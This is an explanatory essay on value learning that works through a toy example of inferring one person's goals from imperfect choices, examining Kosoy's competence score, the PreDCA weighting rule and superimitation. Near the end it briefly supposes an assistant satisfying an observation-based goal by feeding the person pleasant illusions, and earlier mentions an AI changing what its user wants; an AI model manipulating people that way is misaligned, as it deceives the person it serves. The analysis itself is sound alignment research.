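# Acting on several candidate goals inferred from one partly competent person

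## The problem of inferring one person's goals from imperfect behaviour

Goal inference means trying to work out what a person wants from what she does. An assistant has to do some form of this if it is to help someone rather than just obey or imitate her. Suppose Ruth faces the same four choices every week: walk to work with a neighbour or take the bus, bring lunch from home or eat at a café with colleagues, accept a Friday evening shift or decline it, and join a walking club's Sunday hike or stay at home. Each week she takes the bus, brings her lunch, works the shift and goes on the hike. After watching her for a year, what should an assistant conclude that she wants?

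Money, health and company are all plausible goals. The table gives the value of a yes compared with a no under each goal, in euros for money, points on an invented scale for health, and hours spent with other people for company.

| Choice | Ruth's answer | Money (euros) | Health (points) | Company (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to work | no | +6 | +1 | +1 |
| Bring lunch | yes | +60 | +6 | −2 |
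| Friday shift | yes | +45 | −4 | −4 |
| Sunday hike | yes | −9 | +7 | +8 |

None of these goals fits Ruth exactly. A person who cared only about money would walk to work and save the train fare for the hike. Someone who cared only about health would walk and refuse the shift, and someone who wanted only company would also eat at the café. Still, none of the three is an absurd guess about what Ruth wants, and taking the bus is a mistake under all of them.

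### Policies, utility functions and inverse reinforcement learning

A policy specifies what an agent does in every situation it may meet. Ruth's policy has four entries, each yes or no, so she has 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible policies. In the order of the table, hers is no, yes, yes, yes. A real person's policy is vastly larger, because what she does next can depend on everything she has seen and done.

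A utility function assigns a numerical score to each outcome. The agent prefers the option with the highest expected score, which is the average of the scores of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The zero and the unit of the scores are arbitrary. If scores are measured in euros, switching to cents multiplies every score by 100, and including a fixed weekly wage of 500 euros adds the same amount to every score. Neither change affects which option has the highest expected score. More generally, the utility functions U and aU + b describe the same preferences for any positive a and any b.

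Stretching the scale unevenly, however, can change which option scores higher. If each euro counts the same, an even chance of 100 euros or nothing is worth 50 and beats a certain 45. If each sum is scored by its square root, more money still scores higher than less, but the certain 45 now wins by 6.7 to 5. The ratios between differences in score therefore carry information about a person, but the zero and the unit are arbitrary. This is harmless when there is only one goal. With three columns in three different units, the table doesn't show whether 45 euros outweigh four hours of company.

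Inverse reinforcement learning studies how to recover a person's utility function from their behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward, which is utility received step by step, and a machine learns a policy that collects a lot of it. The inverse problem is to find the reward given the policy. Stuart Russell posed it in 1998, and he and Andrew Ng published early algorithms for it in 2000. The simplest version assumes the person is an expert who makes no mistakes, and keeps only the utility functions under which no other policy would do better than hers.

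### From perfect optimality to graded competence

If we assume that Ruth acts perfectly optimally, we must rule out money, health and company as her goals, because walking would serve each of them better. We are left with a goal in which taking the bus is valuable in itself. Ruth may like the bus. But the same assumption would make us treat everyone's habits, oversights and failures of nerve as things they wanted, and an assistant that acted on it would protect Ruth's mistakes as carefully as it protected her wishes.

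A common fix is to assume that the person errs at random, usually picking the better option but sometimes the worse one. This works badly when the same error repeats. Suppose the model treats Ruth's choice each week as a separate random draw, with a probability below one half of picking the worse option. If the bus were the worse option, the probability of her taking it 52 weeks in a row would be below 1 in 4.5 quadrillion, so anyone using the model would infer that she prefers the bus. The model could instead include her actual failings, such as oversleeping, but somebody would have to know what they all are. *The hard core of alignment is robustifying RL*, an essay on why it is hard to make a machine share a person's preferences, makes this objection to assistance games, a family of models in which a machine works for a person whose goal only she knows. According to the essay, these models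 seem to work when the person is perfectly rational or when the designer can state exactly how she departs from rationality, but neither condition holds for real people.

Vanessa Kosoy, who leads research on a mathematical theory of agents, has proposed a way to measure a person's competence without a list of their errors. It measures competence relative to a candidate goal, which is a utility function that the person's behaviour may be serving. Policies are drawn at random from a reference distribution, a probability distribution over the policies the person might have had. The smaller the share of these that serve the goal at least as well as the person's actual policy, the more competent the person is relative to that goal. The competence score g is minus the base-2 logarithm of this share, so each additional point means the share is half as large.

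Suppose all 16 of Ruth's policies are equally likely. Her own policy brings in 60 + 45 − 9 = 96 euros a week. Three others bring in more (102, 105 and 111 euros), so the share of policies that do at least as well as hers is 4/16 and g is 2. For health, her policy scores 9 points and three others do at least as well, so g is again 2. For company, her policy gives her 2 hours, and eight policies, including her own, give at least that, so g is 1. A perfect policy with no ties would have a share of 1/16 and a g of 4.

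This calculation measures only how unlikely Ruth would be to do as well as she does by accident. It doesn't explain why she takes the bus. It also addresses an old puzzle, that any behaviour that looks like a fair attempt at a goal also looks like a hopeless attempt at the opposite goal. If Ruth were trying to lose money, 13 of the 16 policies would do at least as well as hers, and g would be about 0.3.

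A harder problem is that one can always invent a goal that Ruth's behaviour serves perfectly, namely the goal of answering no, yes, yes, yes. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann have used reasoning of this kind to argue that behaviour alone cannot reveal what a person wants. Kosoy disagrees. She proposes penalising each goal for the length of its description, so that a goal which merely spells out the behaviour gains nothing from its perfect fit. Whether that is enough depends on what counts as a short description. Ruth's policy has only four entries, so the penalty makes little difference in her case, though it would make more for a far longer policy.

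Some critics reject attempts to infer a person's goals because, they argue, people have no utility functions. Kosoy replies that this objection would also rule out asking whether an assistant is good for a person, since that question assumes the person has something like values, at least approximately. She compares values to the sun's centre of mass. Astronomers use it without trouble, although it has no exact definition because nobody can say precisely which particles belong to the sun. Her reply justifies talking about a person's values, but it does not show that a single utility function approximates them closely enough, which depends on how people actually behave.

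### Three sources of ambiguity

Several goals can fit one person for quite different reasons, and the remedies differ too.

Some utility functions differ in ways that no behaviour could reveal. For example, changing a function's zero point or unit doesn't affect behaviour. The exact value of an outcome that a good policy never reaches may also make no difference. A strong Go player makes the same moves whether a bizarre position that she always avoids counts as −1 or as −1.01. Kosoy had conjectured that if one ideal policy is optimal for two utility functions, the functions must be equivalent in a precise local sense. When a reader raised a case like the Go position, Kosoy agreed that the conjecture was false as stated, because one can change the scores that follow any action the policy never takes, and she suggested ways to fix it. Such differences don't matter while the assistant stays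 on the paths the person takes herself, but they start to matter when it has options that she never had.

Ambiguity also comes from situations the assistant has never observed. Nobody has offered Ruth a job abroad, and the assistant can learn little from her four weekly answers about how she would respond. Observing her for longer helps, and so does asking her. Kosoy's basic set-up avoids this difficulty by assuming that the assistant receives the person's complete policy, including what she would do in circumstances that never arise. This is a strong assumption, and Kosoy counts how to obtain such a policy among the major problems for any practical use of the idea.

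If a person is moderately competent, several candidate goals remain possible even without these two difficulties. Suppose the table is the whole of Ruth's world and the assistant knows her four answers for certain. Her policy still ranks in the top quarter for both money and health, and the best policies for those two goals differ on the shift and the hike. Ten more years of the same answers would not change the counts.

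Ruth's goal would be easier to infer if she were more skilled. If she walked, brought lunch, worked the shift and skipped the hike, the share for money would fall to 1/16, while health would stand at 11/16 and company at 15/16, and few observers would doubt that she wanted money. But that policy is already optimal for money, so the assistant could not improve on it. Kosoy points out this tension in her own proposal. One can hope to infer the goal more or less exactly only as competence grows without limit, and at that limit the assistant has no room to improve on the person's behaviour. At any lower level of competence, mistakes about the goal may cancel out whatever the assistant gains by pursuing it more skilfully.

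### Where the proposal comes from

Kosoy's work on inferring goals belongs to the learning-theoretic agenda, which she first described in 2018. It aims for a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents that would let researchers prove, under stated assumptions, that a given AI design serves its user. In November 2021 she published *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, a formal framework in which an agent reasons about the world without giving itself a privileged place in it, and can ask which computations the universe is running. The framework therefore treats people and machines as programs that the universe runs.

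In 2022 she presented a protocol built on that framework, called PreDCA (Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance). A precursor is any agent that could have prevented the AI from existing by acting differently. This includes the person who pressed the start button and, in principle, a cat that could have chewed through the power cable. Classification therefore picks out the user from among the precursors, for instance by requiring a close causal link to the AI and a level of competence within the human range. Assistance means inferring the user's utility function and acting to raise it. The AI bases this inference only on the user as they were before it started, so it gains nothing by changing what the user wants. The protocol uses the measure of competence to help identify both which programs are agents and what their goals are.

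Kosoy renamed the protocol Physicalist Superimitation in her April 2023 overview of the agenda. She uses "superimitation" to mean taking another agent's policy and producing behaviour that pursues the same goals significantly better. She keeps the name in *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, where she presents the protocol as one possible approach. That document is an undated request for funds to hire a third researcher at her group, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL).

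The proposal's latest name is Computational Superimitation, or COSI. *The hard core of alignment is robustifying RL* uses this name and warns that very few people understand the proposal's assumptions well enough to question them. Kosoy answered that she does hope to see a superintelligent system built on COSI or a descendant of it, but only once the theory is much further along and has survived tests on small models. She also requires that waiting for still stronger validation has become infeasible, because other projects are about to produce an unaligned superintelligence and refuse to coordinate on a pause. The new name has not come with a new full statement of the proposal. The 2023 overview is still the most recent long account on the list of Kosoy's posts, and the research entries from 2025 are papers on learning theory.

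The 2022 version came with a formula that gives each candidate goal a weight, which is higher for goals the person serves well and that take few words to specify. The 2023 overview refers to inferring the user's utility function in the singular, but counts every function at or near the best score as a candidate. Reaching one decision from those candidates is a separate problem.

### Reward uncertainty and moral uncertainty

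Researchers have studied two problems that resemble this one. Under reward uncertainty, an assistant does not know which goal it should serve. The usual models assume that the person has such a goal and acts on it, so whatever she does or says is evidence about it. Under moral uncertainty, an agent does not know which moral theory is right, and so may not know, for example, whether she may break a promise to bring about slightly more good. Her evidence consists mostly of arguments and of judgements about particular cases, since watching other people will not settle the question.

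Like reward uncertainty, the assistant's problem with Ruth is about what one particular person wants, so facts about her are relevant and she can answer questions. It also resembles moral uncertainty, because the candidate goals have no common unit. Models with random error partly avoid this difficulty, since they relate the size of a utility difference to how often the person chooses wrongly. A competence score based on counting policies does not include that relation. Multiplying the money column by ten leaves the same four policies at the top, so the score stays at 2 and provides no information about how much a euro should count against an hour. Moral philosophers have long faced the same difficulty in comparing theories that each measure value on their own scale. Their task is harder in one respect, because some moral theories only rank actions or forbid them outright, whereas every candidate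 goal for Ruth is already a utility function.

The comparison with moral uncertainty also makes it unclear what the weights represent. Under ordinary reward uncertainty, they are probabilities, and exactly one candidate goal is the true one. But for a moderately competent person, there may be no further fact that makes money her goal rather than health, or she may be pursuing both at once.

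## How moderate competence produces a weighted set of goals

The formula that turns a person's behaviour into weights comes from Kosoy's 2022 talk presenting PreDCA. Most readers know it from another writer's account of the talk, which opens with a warning that it may contain misunderstandings. One reader noticed a reversed inequality, which the writer corrected after asking Kosoy. Kosoy has called the formula her best guess after thinking about it for a short time. She is fairly optimistic that some formula along these lines is correct but far from confident about this one, and she wants theorems showing that it behaves as it should.

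### The weighting rule

Before the assistant has observed the person, the rule gives each utility function U a support of 2^(−K(U)). Here K(U) is the description length of U, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies it. This support equals the chance of producing that program by tossing a coin for each bit. A goal that takes ten more bits to specify starts with about a thousandth as much support.

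The assistant then finds the share of reference policies that serve U at least as well as the person's policy does, and divides by it:

weight of U ∝ 2^(−K(U)) ÷ share(U)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". To get the final weights, the assistant adds up the results for all the candidate goals and divides each one by the total. In terms of the competence score g, dividing by the share is the same as multiplying by 2^g:

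weight of U ∝ 2^(g(U) − K(U))

Each extra point of competence at a goal doubles its weight relative to the others, and each extra bit needed to describe the goal halves it. *Project proposal testing the IBP definition of agent*, a plan for theoretical and experimental work on Kosoy's ideas, gives the rule in this form (IBP stands for infra-Bayesian physicalism). The slightly older *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* defines the competence score for one fixed goal at a time and suggests a reference distribution that favours simple policies.

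### Ruth's goals with numbers

The columns in Ruth's table have three different units, so simpler goals make the arithmetic easier to follow. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, Ruth's choices on lunch, shift, hike and walk, in that order, give the policy 1110. Each of three candidate goals has a target policy, and a policy's score under a goal is the number of its four answers that match the target.

Goal A has the target 1111, which would suit someone who wants to be thrifty and active. Goal B has the target 1100, which would suit someone who wants money and a rest from exercise. Goal C has the target 1110, which matches everything Ruth does, including taking the bus. Let their description lengths be 2, 3 and 4 bits, although real goals would take far more. All 16 policies are equally likely.

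Ruth matches three of the four answers in A's target. Five of the 16 possible policies match at least three, namely the target itself and the four that differ from it in one answer, so the share for A is 5/16. The same count gives 5/16 for B. Only Ruth's own policy matches all four answers in C's target, so the share for C is 1/16.

| Goal | Target | K | Ruth's score | Share | g | 2^(−K) ÷ share | Weight |
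|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1111 | 2 | 3 | 5/16 | 1.7 | 0.8 | 4/11 (36%) |
| B | 1100 | 3 | 3 | 5/16 | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2/11 (18%) |
| C | 1110 | 4 | 4 | 1/16 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 5/11 (45%) |

Goal C scores 2.3 points higher than goal A on competence but takes two more bits to describe, so it ends up about a third of a bit ahead. No goal gets half the weight, so by the rule's weights, an assistant that acted on C alone would probably be acting on the wrong goal.

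Other people's behaviour would give very different results. If someone answered 1111, the shares for A, B and C would be 1/16, 11/16 and 5/16, and A would get almost all the weight. If someone answered 1001, the shares would be 11/16, 11/16 and 15/16. On each goal, most policies do at least that well, so the assistant would learn very little.

| Policy observed | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (description length only) | 57% | 29% | 14% |
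| 1001 | 59% | 30% | 11% |
| 1110 (Ruth) | 36% | 18% | 45% |
| 1111 | 91% | 4% | 5% |

The weights for the person who answers 1001 mostly reflect the assistant's assumptions about which goals are simple. These weights would look as exact as Ruth's, so an assistant needs to know the competence scores too.

The rule also never eliminates a goal. A share cannot exceed 1, so even a goal that the person serves as badly as possible keeps its starting support, and it falls behind the others only because their support grows. Assuming that the person acts perfectly would have left only C of the three goals.

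### Whether the weights are probabilities

The project proposal describes the formula's result as the probability that the agent has the utility function U. By Bayes' rule, this probability is proportional to the starting support for U multiplied by the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed behaviour if U is the goal. The formula uses 1/share in place of the likelihood. Is 1/share a likelihood under any account of how people come to behave as they do?

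Suppose Ruth has goal U and is competent enough to score at least t on it, but is otherwise random. Her policy is then a random draw from the reference policies that score at least t. Let r be the probability of her policy in the full reference distribution. If her policy scores at least t, the chance of drawing it is r divided by the total probability of all reference policies that score at least t. Otherwise, the chance is zero.

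Raising the threshold leaves fewer policies to draw from, which makes Ruth's policy more likely, until the threshold exceeds her score and the likelihood drops to zero. The best-fitting threshold is therefore her score, where the likelihood is r ÷ share(U). Since r is the same for every goal, it cancels out when goals are compared, leaving 1/share(U). For Ruth, r is 1/16. Under C, her score is four matches, which only her policy reaches, so the likelihood is 1. Under A, her score is three matches, which five policies reach, so the likelihood is 1/5.

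On this account, the whole policy is drawn at random, once. If Ruth's policy contains a single entry for the bus, taking it every week for a year counts as one mistake, whereas it would count as 52 under the model of random error from week to week.

The assistant's mistake is to pick the threshold after seeing what Ruth does, and separately for each goal. Bayes' rule requires it to average over the thresholds it thought possible beforehand. Suppose it considered every threshold from 0 to 4 equally likely. The numbers of policies that reach these thresholds are 16, 15, 11, 5 and 1, respectively. Under A or B, Ruth's policy reaches every threshold except 4, so its average likelihood is (1/16 + 1/15 + 1/11 + 1/5 + 0) ÷ 5, or 0.084. Under C it also reaches 4, and the average is 0.284. Multiplying these averages by the starting support of 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16, then rescaling to total 100%, gives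 A 43%, B 21% and C 36%.

A now leads, although Ruth's behaviour hasn't changed. A started with four times as much support as C. With the best-fitting thresholds, her behaviour is five times as likely under C as under A, which is enough to put C ahead. Averaging over thresholds lowers that ratio to 3.4, because the assistant had no particular reason to expect a perfect score from her, and 3.4 is too low to overcome A's initial lead.

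For longer policies, the size of this effect depends on the assistant's prior beliefs about Ruth's competence. Suppose it thinks she is equally likely to have been drawn from all policies, the best half, the best quarter, the best eighth and so on. The average likelihood of a policy with a competence score of g is then proportional to 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^g, which is 2^(g+1) − 1. Once g is more than a few points, this is almost exactly twice 2^g. The factor of two applies to every goal and cancels, so the PreDCA rule is very nearly Bayes' rule.

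But suppose the assistant thinks every top percentage equally likely, so that Ruth is as likely to come from the best 10% as from the best 90%. If we ignore ties, the average likelihood is then proportional to the natural logarithm of 1/share, and so to g. Under the PreDCA rule, a goal with a score of 40 would have about a billion times the likelihood of one with a score of 10. Here it would have only four times the likelihood, so description length would determine the goals' weights almost entirely.

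The assumption that suits the PreDCA rule is the more plausible one for people. Random policies for a human body would mostly produce aimless twitching, so almost every living person achieves goals such as staying fed better than all but a tiny share of those policies. But this is still an assumption, and anyone who wants to call the weights probabilities has to defend it.

The programming language used to measure description length also matters. Changing the language can lengthen or shorten each description by up to a fixed number of bits. If C took five bits instead of four, A would lead under the original rule, with 47% to C's 29%. In a long policy, a few bits matter little when one goal scores 500 and another scores 100, but they can decide between two goals that the person serves about equally well.

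Even with a good assumption about competence and an agreed language, the derivation works only if Ruth has a single goal. If she doesn't, the weights measure how well each candidate fits her behaviour relative to its length, and are not probabilities.

### Choosing the best goal or averaging over goals

In her 2023 overview, Kosoy approaches the same problem by measuring how strongly a policy looks like the pursuit of any goal. She gives three versions of this measure, which she calls the Algorithmic Descriptive Agency Measure. In all three, a candidate consists of a utility function and a set of starting beliefs about the world, and a long description of either counts against it. Ruth's case has no uncertainty about the world, so we can leave the beliefs out.

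For each goal, the version Kosoy slightly prefers takes the length of the shortest description of any policy that serves the goal at least as well as the observed one, and subtracts the length of the goal's own description. It then takes the highest result across all goals. If each of Ruth's 16 possible policies takes four bits to describe, A gets 4 − 2 = 2, B gets 1 and C gets 0, so A fits best.

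A second version uses the competence score instead of the shortest policy, so the measure is the highest value of g − K. C gets 0, A −0.3 and B −1.3, so C fits best. The two versions disagree because the first depends only on the shortest policy that would do as well as Ruth's, while the second depends on how many such policies there are.

The remaining version averages 1/share over all goals, with simpler goals counting for more, and then takes the logarithm. For Ruth's three goals, the sum is 0.8 + 0.4 + 1.0 = 2.2, and its base-2 logarithm is 1.1. The PreDCA rule divides by this same sum to get the final weights. The averaging version uses every candidate goal to measure how agent-like a policy is, and each goal's PreDCA weight is the fraction of the sum that it contributed.

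Kosoy leaves open whether all three versions always agree to within a constant. Even if they do, the order of Ruth's goals would still depend on which version the assistant used, because the goals are only one or two bits apart.

The overview does not specify how close to the highest value a goal must be to count as a candidate. With a margin of one bit, Kosoy's preferred version keeps A and B and drops C, while the version based on g keeps C and A and drops B. Under the PreDCA rule, a one-bit margin keeps every goal with at least half the highest weight.

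This ambiguity would matter less if it disappeared as people became more competent. Kosoy's uniqueness conjecture was an attempt to show that it would, in the extreme case where the policy is AIXI for some computable utility function. AIXI is an idealised agent with unlimited computing power that considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones more weight, and maximises expected utility. The conjecture says that if one policy is AIXI for two computable utility functions, they are locally equivalent. Two functions are locally equivalent if every possible history has a neighbourhood, made up of all the histories that begin the same way up to some point, where one function equals the other multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. The number and the constant may differ between neighbourhoods.

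The conjecture fails in the Go example because of positions that the policy never reaches. Another reader found a problem that arises even on the path the policy takes. Suppose a history scores 1 − 2^(−n) under one goal and 1 − 3^(−n) under another, where n is the number of times in a row the agent takes a certain action from the start. Always taking that action is ideal for both goals. But no single multiplier and constant will convert one score into the other for all histories near an endless run of that action, however narrowly "near" is defined. The reader conceded that such a policy is too simple to count as perfectly agentic by Kosoy's measure, so a stronger condition on the policy might exclude it. However, the reader suspected that the problem would return in more complicated cases.

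In earlier notes, Kosoy had conjectured that if a policy is competent enough at two goals, the best policy for one is also nearly the best for the other. This would be more directly useful to an assistant, which could then pick the wrong goal and do little harm. She came to think that her formal statement of this was false too, though another version might work. Nothing like it holds at Ruth's level of competence. The best policy for A scores three out of four on C and only two out of four on B, and Ruth does better on both by herself. Kosoy's doubt about whether an imperfectly inferred goal leaves room for improvement starts from such cases.

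### Goals that only describe the behaviour

C gains no net advantage from having a target that simply copies what Ruth does. With 16 equally likely policies, its perfect fit adds four points of competence, but its description takes four bits, so the two cancel. The same is true for longer policies. A goal that lists n unrelated yes-or-no answers takes about n bits to describe and gets a competence score of n.

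C leads only because Ruth faces so few choices. Suppose she faced forty, and goal A still had yes as the target for all of them and a description length of two bits. If she matched the target thirty times, with no pattern in her ten exceptions, only about one policy in 900 would do at least as well. A's result before the final division would be 900 ÷ 4 = 225, while a goal that listed all forty of her answers would still get 1, so the length penalty would work as Kosoy intended.

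The method stops working when the behaviour follows a pattern. If all ten exceptions were about walking, the goal "say yes except to walking" might take six bits to describe. If all policies were equally likely, that goal would get a competence score of 40, and its result would be 2^34, about 17 billion. The assistant would conclude with near certainty that Ruth wants to avoid walking. That could be true, but the assistant would also conclude that she wants any bad habit she repeats regularly.

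A commenter on the write-up of Kosoy's talk raised a general form of this objection. Over a lifetime, a person may perform more actions than the number of bits needed to specify her brain. The description of the goal of acting exactly as her brain would act stops growing once it includes the brain, but the goal's competence score increases with every further action, so eventually it outweighs every ordinary goal. Behaviour with no pattern gives no such advantage, because naming one of N possible actions adds log2 N bits to the goal's description, which is exactly what the competence score gains. Another commenter thought the problem would arise here too, because each extra action divides the share by N but adds only one symbol to the description, but this overlooks how many bits the symbol takes.

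One can reply to the general objection by using a reference distribution that favours simple policies, as *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* suggests. If the person's policy takes b bits to describe, the distribution gives it a probability of about 2^(−b). The policies that do at least as well as hers always include her own, so their share cannot fall much below 2^(−b), and g cannot rise much above b for any goal. The goal of acting exactly like her takes about b bits to describe, so its g cannot be much greater than its description length, however long she lives. For a goal with a much shorter description, g can still exceed the description length.

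Excluding contrived goals this way has a drawback. If simple policies are common in the reference distribution, serving a goal well is no longer impressive when a simple policy also serves it well. "Say yes to everything" is a very simple policy, so if Ruth does nearly as well as that policy at goal A, her performance is weaker evidence about her goals than it was when all policies were equally likely. Goals that are easy to state and hard to achieve, such as winning at chess, gain the most weight. One can also use the reference distribution to set the units in which different goals are compared.

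Measuring a policy only by the length of its program causes difficulty even in chess. A short program can play perfectly by searching every possible continuation, given an absurd amount of time, so by this measure a simple policy can also do what a brilliant player does. When a reader made this point in general terms, Kosoy agreed that it was important and said she regards the present measure as a toy model. A realistic measure would count the time and other resources a policy uses as well as its length. It would also have to be computable, since no program can calculate the description length of every utility function. Supporters of PreDCA expect an AI to estimate these quantities and improve its estimates as it learns.

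Another way to keep out contrived goals is to restrict what a goal can be about. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) do this in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* with maximum entropy goal-directedness, which measures how much assuming a goal helps to predict behaviour. For every level of success an agent could have at a goal, they find the most random policy that achieves that level. They then take the policy that best predicts what the agent does and measure how much better it predicts than uniform guessing.

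One of their examples is a mouse that goes towards a piece of cheese 80% of the time. The best-fitting policy also goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8, and the mouse scores 0.19, compared with 0.69 for a mouse that always goes towards the cheese. Multiplying the value of the cheese by ten doesn't change this score or Kosoy's. But a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, whereas Kosoy's score distinguishes pursuing a goal from defeating it.

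When the goal is unknown, MacDermott and colleagues choose the candidate with the highest score. They don't weight the candidates or penalize complexity. They avoid contrived goals by choosing which variables a goal can depend on. For example, a goal can depend on where the mouse ends up but not on which way it turned. They warn that the result depends heavily on this choice. If Ruth's goals can refer directly to her answers, as A, B and C do, then C gets the maximum of 4 bits, while A and B get about 0.75 each.

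One of their experiments shows that the choice of variables does not remove every unwanted goal. A simulated agent had to cross a grid to reach a target area while avoiding a cliff. The researchers enlarged the target area step by step and gave the agent an optimal policy each time. As the area grew, the agent's score for its actual goal fell, because more policies could now reach the area. But its score for the best-fitting goal stayed high, because the agent always headed for the nearest part of the area and so appeared to be aiming for those squares in particular. Kosoy's competence score also rises when fewer policies could do as well, so it too favours narrow goals unless describing them takes enough extra bits.

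### Goals that ordinary behaviour cannot separate

The length penalty can also count against a person's real goal. A commenter on PreDCA compared two utility functions for human happiness. One counts certain chemical states in the brain. The other is closer to what people would value if they were much wiser, and assigns no value to keeping brains in vats and stimulating them into bliss. The second probably takes longer to specify. An ordinary person's behaviour, such as feeding her children and visiting her friends, serves both about equally well compared with random policies. The shares are therefore nearly equal, and the simpler function gets more weight.

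The difference does not shrink as the assistant observes more of the same behaviour. Suppose a fourth candidate for Ruth, goal D, agreed with A on all four of her choices but also assigned a value to a fifth option that nobody has offered her. If describing D took one more bit than describing A, D would have half of A's weight whether the assistant observed Ruth for one year or fifty. If the wiser notion of happiness took ten more bits to describe than the chemical one, the odds against it would stay at about a thousand to one.

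The complete policy, which Kosoy assumes the assistant has, presumably includes refusing the vat, and refusing may serve the second notion of happiness better than the first. But the competence score compares policies by their expected scores, so a refusal counts only in proportion to how likely the offer is and how much depends on it. If the calculation treats such offers as very rare, the refusal will barely change the share for either goal. Giving those situations a higher probability would make it count for more, but someone would then have to decide which unlikely situations deserve a higher probability.

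Supporters of PreDCA have hoped that the length penalty would leave out the person's biases and weaknesses, because values combined with a list of these take longer to describe than the values alone. That may well happen with irregular mistakes, like those in the example with forty choices. But the penalty applies to every additional detail of a goal, so it will remove a considered exception as readily as a weakness if the person's behaviour gives no strong evidence for either.

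## When acting on the set improves on copying the person

An assistant can help Ruth without inferring any goal, by doing whatever she would have done. If its actions have the same effects as hers, a perfect copy achieves what she wants exactly as well as she would, whatever that is. Goal inference therefore has to serve her better than copying does to be worth using.

An assistant that sees only examples of a person's behaviour may find even copying difficult. Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, consider questions with a huge number of acceptable answers, such as a maths problem with millions of valid solutions. Predicting which solution a particular student would write requires a model of that student. They show that a learner can do nearly as well as the student without such a model if it has a list of candidate rewards that includes the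 true one. The number of examples it needs grows only with the logarithm of the length of the list, and the student need not be perfect. However, they don't guarantee that the learner will do better than the student.

Kosoy wants superimitation to do better than copying the person, though she has pointed out a difficulty herself. There is little to improve when someone is competent enough for their goals to be clear, and with a less competent person, errors in inferring the goals may cancel the gain from pursuing them more effectively.

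### Room for improvement against errors of inference

In the four-choice example, suppose each choice is worth one unit under every goal, so a policy loses one unit for each answer that differs from the target of Ruth's true goal. Her policy, 1110, is one answer away from both A's target, 1111, and B's target, 1100. Compared with copying her, an assistant that follows A gains one unit if A is right and loses one if B is right.

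Following an inferred target beats copying the person only if the target contains fewer errors than the person's own behaviour. Ruth makes at most one mistake under any of the three candidate goals, so the assistant has to infer her goal perfectly to do better than she does.

The trade-off is less severe when a person reveals her goal through many choices. Suppose again that Ruth faces forty choices and matches a simple target in thirty of them, with no pattern in the exceptions. If the only other candidate is the goal of giving exactly her forty answers, the weights favor the simple target by 225 to 1. Compared with copying her, following the simple target gains ten units if it is right and loses ten if it is wrong, so the expected gain is about 9.9. Adding other candidates, such as goals that allow a few exceptions, would make the assistant less certain. Still, a moderately competent person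 can both leave a lot to improve and provide good evidence of her goal.

Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, proved a more general condition. They assume that the learner estimates a reward for each state of the world as a weighted sum of features of that state. The learner is certain to outperform the person if

person's shortfall > optimisation error + 2ε ÷ (1 − γ)

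The shortfall is the gap between her expected total reward and the best possible total. The optimisation error is the largest difference, for any feature, between how often it occurs under the learner's policy and under the truly best one. ε is the largest error in the estimated reward of any state, and γ is a discount factor below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.99, an ε of only 0.01 requires a shortfall of more than 2.

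This inequality expresses Kosoy's difficulty. As the person becomes more competent, the left side shrinks, and the learner remains certain to do better than the person only if the errors on the right shrink faster. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a learner that fails it may still do better than the person. The learner cannot check the condition without knowing the true reward.

### What the weighted sum guarantees

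The assistant can choose the policy with the highest weighted sum of scores instead of settling on one goal. With the weights from the PreDCA rule (4/11 for A, 2/11 for B and 5/11 for C), that policy is 1110, which is what Ruth already does.

| Policy | A | B | C | Weighted sum | Weighted sum without C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1110 (copying) | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3.45 | 3.00 |
| 1111 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3.18 | 3.33 |
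| 1100 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2.82 | 2.67 |

Because every choice is worth one unit, the sum works like a weighted vote on each one. The assistant overrules Ruth only where goals with more than half the weight favour the other answer. Only A favours walking, and A has 36% of the weight. Averaging over levels of competence raised that to 43%, still less than half.

Suppose the assistant drops C because C merely describes Ruth's habits. A then has a weight of 2/3 and B has 1/3, and the best policy is 1111. Compared with copying, the assistant gains one unit if A is right and loses one if B is right, so the expected gain is 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. But if Ruth does like the bus, she loses a unit. The assistant improves on copying only if it excludes a goal that fits her behaviour perfectly, and her behaviour cannot justify excluding it.

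Choosing by the weighted sum can never look worse than copying by the assistant's own reckoning. Let w_i be the weight of candidate i, U_i(π) the score of policy π under it, and h the person's policy. The weighted sum is S(π) = Σ w_i U_i(π). If the assistant is able to carry out h, then h is one of the policies it compares, so the best policy π* satisfies S(π*) ≥ S(h). Subtracting one side from the other gives

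Σ w_i [U_i(π*) − U_i(h)] ≥ 0

Each bracket is the gain over copying under one goal. The weighted average of these gains can be positive even when some are negative. If the gain under the true goal is negative, copying would have been better for the person, as happens to Ruth under B.

The inequality also limits the loss under any single goal. If the goal has weight w, the loss cannot exceed the weighted gains under all the other goals, divided by w. For B, the limit is (2/3 × 1) ÷ 1/3 = 2 units, and the actual loss is 1. For a goal with a weight of one in a thousand, the limit is too loose to offer much protection. The proof also works for any weights, even absurd ones, so it gives the person reason to trust the assistant only if she already has reason to trust the weights.

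### Advantages the assistant could have

Kosoy addresses the difficulty by giving the assistant some advantage over the person. If a person acts close to optimally given her own abilities, her goals are fairly clear, but an assistant that can do things she can't may still achieve them better than she does.

The assistant may improve on copying the person if it has a larger set of actions or observations than she does. Kosoy describes a version in which each of the assistant's actions and observations corresponds to one of the person's, and the assistant scores its own history by translating it into hers. But an assistant that receives the signals of a person enjoying herself has not given the person any enjoyment. In another version, the two act side by side, and the assistant sees everything the person sees and does. If her utility function depends only on what she observes, though, the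 assistant can satisfy it by feeding her pleasant illusions. Kosoy hopes to remove this problem with utility functions about the world itself rather than about observations. It is also unclear how an assistant could observe a person so completely.

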